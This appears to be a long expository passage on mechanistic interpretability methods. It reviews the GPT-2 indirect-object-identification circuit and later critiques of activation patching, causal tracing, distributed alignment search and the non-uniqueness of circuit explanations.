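The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to explain a behaviour of a language model from beginning to end. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

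A simple algorithm solves the task. It lists the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry out this algorithm. They focused on its 144 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. A head "attends to" the positions it copies most from.

They worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on. For the other input they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

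| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using information from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
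| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

Patching showed which heads mattered but not what they do, so Wang and colleagues ran further tests for each class. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write to the output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

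When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly supplied the name instead.

They then tested the whole circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness.** With every head outside the circuit set to its average, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full network's. The circuit alone therefore achieved 87% of the network's performance.
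- **Completeness.** If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should leave the two alike. They stayed alike when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit should be needed. For each one, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value.

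The second test is needed because a network may contain two copies of a mechanism, either of which would be enough. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful but omit half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Judged on faithfulness alone, it would have seemed the better explanation, but it failed the completeness test even for random removals.

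Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 would fail. If the network relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The experiment still tested the explanation, because the prediction could have been wrong.

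### What later work changed

A success rate of 77% on sentences with both names repeated is also a problem for the explanation. The algorithm discards every repeated name, so it should have nothing left to choose from. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on such sentences and found that it did *better* than the full network:

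| Mentions of Mary | Full network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

This happened because of how the circuit was tested. To isolate it, researchers ablate every path outside it, including the paths by which a second "Mary" would reach the heads that detect repetition. Those paths are intact in the full network, but in the isolated circuit only the second "John" reaches these heads, so the circuit always correctly suppresses "John".

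When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all the original heads again and additional connections from the extra words. The list of heads therefore still applied to the longer sentences, but the three-step algorithm described only the kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues had used.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) adds detail about the parts by analysing the task with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few "features", which are often easier to interpret than single units. The features matched several of the published classes of heads. The analysis also showed that word order matters. A feature that marks a name after "and" helps the name movers select Mary when the sentence begins "When John and Mary", but not when it begins "When Mary and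 John".

Automatic searches have had mixed results on the same task. The search in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) recovered both negative name movers, and its circuit had a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full network. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with EAP, limited to 5% of the network's connections, had faithfulness scores below zero for several types of sentence, including some the search had been run on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that even the original circuit's score depends on how researchers do the ablation.

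The backup heads have had the most interesting revision. Wang and colleagues described them as heads that take over when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads don't switch on at all. Instead of simply removing a signal, they varied it in steps along a scale λ. At λ = 1 the component has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from a prompt with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 lies halfway between. They then measured how much another component contributed to the correct answer at each step. If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay level and then jump. If it responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

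E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. In the normal network, the component contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it works slightly against the correct answer. Setting λ to 0 removes the signal, and the component's contribution rises to 0.2. An experimenter who looked only after the ablation would see a helpful backup, but the component has followed the same rule throughout, and the ablation only removed the −0.5 term.

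Most of the evidence comes from testing four larger language models on true-or-false questions, where 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, all with a negative slope. This is good evidence that much of the apparent backup is standing opposition that ablation releases. The other three heads remain unexplained, and one of them might still be a backup in the original sense.

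### Attribution graphs

The IOI circuit took a great deal of work by hand, and its parts are whole attention heads, whose roles someone had to work out one at a time. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, start from features and cover a single prompt. Barez and colleagues explain the method. Researchers first train a substitute for the network's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position in the text separately. The substitute approximates their output with features, only a few of which are active on any input. The graph then shows which active features influence which others, and how strongly. For one feature s acting on another feature t, the strength of the connection is roughly

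A(s → t) = activation of s × sensitivity of t to what s writes,

added up over all the layers to which s writes.

Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original network for two reasons. The substitute only approximates the MLPs, so a connection in the graph may have no counterpart in the network. The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. A graph of the IOI task would therefore omit a central step, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

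We can test a graph that explains a network's answer by intervening on the original network. Suppose the graph for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has a feature for Texas that strengthens the answer "Austin". If we suppress that feature in the original network, "Austin" should become less likely. If we replace it with a feature for California, "Sacramento" should become more likely. If neither happens, the connection in the graph is wrong or the network has another route to the answer.

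It is hard to say how often graphs pass such tests. The Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but that figure does not measure how often the graphs' predictions were confirmed. Barez and colleagues complain that work in the field often presents carefully selected examples and may leave out failures. They suggest a more useful figure, the correlation between the importance a method gives each component and the measured effect of intervening on it.

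### Comparing the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks. One part scores how well they find circuits, and the other how well they find where a network stores a given variable. Methods like EAP and methods that learn which connections to remove did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary units. DAS has an advantage here because its training uses the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores.

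Newer work attaches margins of error to the scores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculates intervals that stay valid even if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they are satisfied. On the IOI task, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying activations from clean runs into corrupted ones. With 13 heads, the average recovery was 0.972, and about 100 runs were enough to establish that it was above 0.9.

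Copying the activations of the three name movers alone gave a score of 0.964. These activations come from the clean run and already contain the results of all the heads before them, so the score doesn't show that three heads can do the task on their own. It supports the claim that the answer passes through the name movers, but provides almost no evidence about how GPT-2 finds the right name.

Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept half of the units in a layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value on another image, the simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

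## When does an intervention on a network mislead?

Researchers can overwrite any activation in a network exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. When Asiaee replaced many of a layer's values with values from another image, the layer could end up in a state that no single image produces. The network still gives an output, but that output may reveal little about how it processes ordinary images.

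### States the network never reaches

Suppose that for one kind of input, the activations of two units always lie within a disc of radius 1 around zero. Two inputs give the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), both on the disc's edge. If we patch the second unit's activation from the second input into the first, we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from zero and so outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching single units will produce activations outside the natural region for some pairs of inputs, unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

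They also checked three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. With each method, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another.

To show how this can mislead, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which three hidden units add up to a score. A score above 0 means class A, and 0 means class B. They then tried to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two classes:

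| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The experiment seems to have worked, since both altered inputs now count as A, but the first input's whole score comes from unit 3, which outputs 0 on every natural input. Unit 3 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), and the alteration gave x₄ a value of −0.5, which it never has on natural inputs.

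An alteration can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, a context signal of 0.8 never leads to C on natural inputs, but it does after the alteration. Someone who tested only with the signal at zero would miss this.

An unnatural state is harmless if the later weights cancel the unusual part of the activation, because that part then cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states in real networks, but they demonstrated the hidden pathways only in networks they had built for the purpose. Their results therefore don't show how often such pathways make real experiments misleading.

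As a remedy, Grant and colleagues trained DAS on an artificial task to match natural activations that have the intended values, rather than to produce the intended answers. The distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The new alignments also worked better on classes outside the training set. But the researchers warn that a hidden pathway could still be active despite the smaller distance.

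Another option is to flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that measures how far a patched activation a lies from a component's normal activations:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Here μ is the average normal activation and Σ describes how the normal activations vary together. By default, the library flags any patch with D above 2, which is reasonable for a single number but too strict for a long vector. If the activations follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, a typical vector of 100 numbers has a D of about 10.

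### What replaces the activation, and how to score the result

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the activation. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, which runs from λ = 1 for the normal activation to λ = −1 for the activation from a prompt with the opposite answer, a replacement value v lands at

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the two activations and Δ is the opposite activation minus the normal one.

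Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal activation is 3 and the opposite one is −1, so m = 1 and Δ = −4. The later component from the earlier example, which contributes 0.2 − 0.5λ to the correct answer, then behaves like this:

| Replacement | Value | λ | Later component's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Average over the dataset | 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
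| Value from another input | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The later component seems to do almost nothing after the average ablation, but it looks like a useful backup after the zero ablation. Zero ablation can also have very different effects on different prompts. If the two activations were 1.2 and 0.8, zero would be at λ = −5, far outside the range where the straight-line rule holds.

Such swings occur in real models. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution to the correct answer rose from −2.1 in the normal network to +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues lowered λ. They varied λ in steps, which avoids relying on any single replacement value.

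The choice of score matters as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, returned to the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. GPT-2 small uses the position of the repeated name to decide which name to copy. Makelov et al. used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode this position, then patched along it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This patch should make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name.

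The patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 46.7% on average, but GPT-2 preferred the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. These results are compatible because the original difference of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction still leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, and three patches of this size together could change the answer. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that a drop in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as a reduction of about 50% in the logit difference. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything relevant. Reporting both scores makes sense because a component can contribute to an answer without being able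 to change it alone.

### A path the network does not normally use

When Makelov and colleagues patched the *whole* MLP layer, the logit difference did not fall at all. It rose by 8%. They explain how one direction can do more than the layer that contains it with a network that simply copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units and the output are

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

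Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, and patch along it from an input of 5 into a run on 1. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second. Their values along v differ by 4/√2, and adding 4/√2 times v to the second run gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. Patching only the first or only the second unit would have left the output at 1. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the dormant unit.

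Makelov and colleagues think this is common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the next step compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the output. They tested their direction by removing its disconnected part. A genuine direction should have kept most of its effect, but the intervention then reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%, compared with 46.7% before.

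They also applied DAS to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Intervening on the direction DAS found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse its sign on average. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name the higher logit 74.8% of the time. With the direction's disconnected part removed, the reduction was 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Natural activations nearly always vary partly in directions that later weights map to zero, so they expect a good explanation to include such directions too. They apply the same test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction also fails the test.

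In that calculation, the connected part is shorter than 1, the length the usual patching formula requires. If we rescale the connected part to length 1, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. But the illusory direction passes too, because the network has only one output and both directions then have the same connected part. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the genuine one. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' complaint about the example. This doesn't undermine the result for GPT-2, where patching the whole layer also failed.

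The deeper disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues judge it by how well interventions based on it control the network's behaviour, and a path can give control even if the network doesn't normally use it. That is enough for someone who wants to steer the network, but not for someone who wants to know how it normally finds the answer. On this MLP layer the two sides nearly agree, since Wu and colleagues also found an accuracy of only 4% there, compared with 70% in the residual stream.

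Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the copying network, the sum is exact. Patching the first two units together has no effect, but patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. A search that rewards large effects will find the first direction and leave out the second, which cancels its effect.

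DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small language models. In one film review, patching the whole activation at the verb shifted the model's verdict 9% as much as changing the whole input did, while patching along the direction DAS learned shifted it 86% as much. Much of DAS's extra effect arose because the directions it learned changed how strongly later layers attended to the patched word.

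The training objective accounts for most of the excess. Just before the output, patching everything has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS with its usual objective typically overshot that effect there by 64% to 200%, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of changing the input, it typically came within about 3% of that effect.

They propose reporting the effect of patching the whole activation next to every result from a learned subspace. By this standard, even the effect of the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream looks slightly inflated, because patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream.

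### When later layers make up the loss

Ablating a component can change the output very little because later components compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this phenomenon, found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

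In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the network's running total to a standard size. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions. The total has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the second contribution into 0.8. If we remove the first component, the second contribution becomes 1, although the second component's output before rescaling has not changed. Normalisation seems to matter more in some settings than others, since Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to it.

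Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage self-repair can hide. Removing GPT-2's three name mover heads did little damage, as Wang and colleagues had found, but removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

They prove that measurements of single components in the intact network may be unable to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore measures each component twice:

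growth = effect of ablating it after the main heads are gone − effect of ablating it in the intact network.

A dormant backup scores high, while a component that does nothing or matters equally in both conditions scores 0. The method ranked a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

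The method works only if researchers already know the main heads, and a high score doesn't show that a head was dormant. A head that mildly opposed the correct answer before the removal and strongly supports it afterwards would also score high. This pattern fits the standing opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Whether such heads were dormant or opposing the answer, a small effect from an ablation does not show that a component has a small role.

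### Where to find a fact and where to change it

Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and we want it to give another city. One approach is to find where the model stores the fact and edit the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly.

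Researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact in a language model. They added random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer.

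If the plan were right, edits should succeed most where tracing found the largest effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. One reason may be that tracing had little left to predict, since the average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

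Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit can therefore work by switching on a dormant path, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

Later work has mostly confirmed that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that reached the same conclusion with more models, and proposes choosing layers by gradients, which measure how strongly small changes to the weights would affect the result. According to *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing often pointed to early layers, but editing them seriously damaged the model's general abilities. How well these methods work can also depend on the type of edit. In *Behemoth* (2026), patching identified the best layers for ROME but not for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

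Tracing can still be useful. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in stages instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the last word fragment of the subject, such as "Needle". Edits also worked best at that position and in roughly those layers. Because the layers did not match exactly, Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

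Locating a capability may help more when the goal is to remove it with a small edit. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared components chosen by a causal method with random sets of the same size. The chosen components did better, and their advantage was largest when the edit could change only a few. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the step researchers locate also matters. Tracing from the output tends to find the components that extract an answer, but the model looks up the fact in earlier components. The paper argues that edits to the lookup step are harder to undo or get around.

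All these comparisons are difficult because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing a set of weights in advance and training the model to store certain information there. Researchers can then check whether a method finds those weights, though a fact confined in this way may be easier to find than one learned in ordinary training.

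### Which of these interventions are fat-handed?

An intervention is fat-handed if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses its target, so whether it is fat-handed depends on what the target is. Overwriting an activation is not a fat-handed intervention on that activation, because every other change results from the new value. But researchers often want to study something more abstract, such as the position of the repeated name. Patching the illusory direction is a fat-handed intervention on that position, because it also switches on a dormant path through which the position doesn't normally affect the outcome. Putting the network in an unnatural state is also fat-handed if the state activates a silent unit, but not if later weights cancel the unusual part of the state.

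Zero ablation can be fat-handed too, when it is meant to remove one piece of information but also removes the component's usual level of activation. Otherwise it is not fat-handed, because zero and average ablation set the same variable to different values. A patch is not fat-handed just because two scores for it conflict, since both scores describe the same intervention.

In self-repair, later layers respond to the removal of a component itself, as the mice born without PKMζ did. This doesn't make the removal fat-handed, because Woodward's conditions allow changes along the path from the target to the outcome. The experiment correctly measures the total effect of the removal, but it is a mistake to treat this as the component's normal contribution. The mismatch between tracing and editing also arises without fat-handedness, because tracing restores activations during a single run while editing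 changes weights for every later run. Results from one were never guaranteed to predict results from the other.

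## Can a wrong explanation pass every test?

Suppose researchers avoid all these mistakes, so that every intervention changes only its target and the network stays in states it can reach by itself. An explanation that passes their tests may still have rivals that pass them too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has an input X, two inner units A and B, and an output Y, each of them 0 or 1. It follows three rules:

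- A := X
- B := X
- Y := A OR B

Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either inner unit alone would be enough to produce it.

To look for a circuit, we keep some of the inner units and hold the rest at 0. A circuit can't respond to an intervention on a unit that it leaves out. This table gives the output in each case:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, do(A = 1) | X = 0, do(B = 1) |
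|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest makes things worse, because it discards {A, B}, the only complete one. It also gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}, since swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. Intervening on one unit at a time identifies the complete circuit. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit {B} outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Ablation works here too. If we set A to 0 while X is 1, B keeps the network's output at 1, but the circuit {A} outputs 0.

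Further experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. In this example we know which experiments to add, but in a large network, a second pathway might work only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would reveal it.

Researchers who study a neural network already know its rules, unlike the people the causal hierarchy theorem is about. But their experiments may not settle which shorter description of those rules to accept.

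### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a small network pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit by itself, and 85 circuits made no mistakes. They then read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept only the readings in which all the gates fitted together. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

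An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two readings. Let

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and output = 3u − 4v,

where an output above 0.5 counts as 1. This network also computes XOR:

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We could count u as on when it is at least 1 and v as on when it is at least 1.5. Then u computes OR, v computes AND, and the output is "u and not v". Or we could count u as on when it is at least 2 and v as on when it is at least 0.5. Then u computes AND, v computes OR, and the output is "v and not u". Both readings give the correct output for all four inputs, but they disagree about what each unit computes.

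An interchange intervention can distinguish the OR reading of u from the AND reading. We run the network on (0, 0) but copy in the value of u from a run on (0, 1), which changes u from 0 to 1 and the output from 0 to 3. If u computes OR, this switches it from off to on, so the output should change, as it does. If u computes AND, it is off for both inputs, so the AND reading wrongly predicts that the output will stay the same.

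In the larger XOR network, though, more than one explanation passed the interchange intervention test. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these rival explanations hardly conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm. But if one unit passes a value on unchanged to another, we can reasonably say that either unit stores it. Two different algorithms for one computation are harder to accept, unless the network carries out both.

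The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to about 3,700. These figures exclude networks where the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

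These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Harder tasks may leave fewer competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a single network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they increased the number of gates from one to four, then levelled off.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The researchers conclude that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks needs to show why it would.

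### When any algorithm fits

The alignments in those experiments used whole units. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches a network on every interchange intervention, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
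2. No layer has the same activations for two different inputs.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations produces that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Under the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input. Because there are more real numbers than inputs in the list, the map can translate the activations into new coordinates that each identify the input on their own. Any one coordinate is then enough to look up the value of any variable in the algorithm.

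Now we replace one coordinate with its value from another run. If no ordinary run produces the resulting combination, we are free to choose which activations the map translates it back into. We work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap, then choose activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

We learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score achieved in this way, because the map contains the algorithm. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer.

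The second assumption can fail. In the small hand-built network that compares two pairs of objects, inputs that begin (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations in the first hidden layer. The rival algorithm, which compares the first object with the third, depends on the difference between these inputs, so no map of that layer can make it fit perfectly. Language models are more vulnerable to wrong explanations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly keep all inputs distinct with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

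The researchers also tested whether a computer can learn such maps in practice. They trained a network to compare pairs of objects and tried to align it with the standard algorithm. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the coordinates, the match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. That result alone could suggest that the third layer no longer keeps the results of the network's comparisons in a usable form. Flexible maps also reached a match of more than 80% on networks with random weights.

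For language models, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps reached 100% on models with random weights, at every size tested. A random model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied that ability. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a model that can't do the task violates the fifth assumption.

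The search sometimes failed. One of the algorithms for comparing pairs begins by copying the first object, and every kind of map scored about 50% on it. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain the information.

### The rock that runs a program

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem. They argued that if we can freely choose what a system's states stand for, almost anything runs almost any program. Suppose a program passes through the states 0, 1, 1 and 0. A rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. If we let the first and last temperatures stand for 0 and the middle two stand for 1, the rock has run the program.

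An obvious reply is that the program, unlike the list of temperatures, also determines what would have happened from a different starting state. David Chalmers gave a similar reply in 1996, requiring the parts of a program to correspond to separate parts of the system, with the same causal relations among them.

Geiger and colleagues observe that the theorem amounts to a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. The map gets every interchange intervention right, which meets demands like Chalmers's, yet a network can match any algorithm. The argument doesn't extend to rocks, because the system must be complicated enough and already solve the task.

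Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that a network implements all these algorithms, because each alignment map provides a set of interventions that control the network exactly as its algorithm specifies. But they don't think every such claim explains something. Whoever builds the map has to put the algorithm's answers into it first, so using the map teaches us nothing new about how the network works.

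### Should alignment maps be linear?

One way to avoid triviality is to allow only linear maps. These may be enough, because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, which makes information that lies along a direction in the activations easy for later layers to use.

The experiments on Pythia give this idea some support. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, but a linear map improved roughly in step with the model and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model stores the variable linearly, but admit that they can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so some of the ability may have come from the map.

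However, this restriction assumes an answer to the open question of how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of an activation records the symbol and its size records the position. A search limited to linear maps could miss a variable stored this way, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the network doesn't have it. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but most searches have used linear maps, so this is weak evidence that there are none.

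Restricting alignments to linear maps does not guarantee a single explanation either. The XOR network had 159 perfect alignments even though they used only whole units, which is a stricter limit than allowing any rotation.

### Testing the explanation on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask what the explanation is for. We usually want to know what a network will do next, rather than account for a fixed list of answers it has already given. A good explanation should therefore predict how the network behaves on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation.

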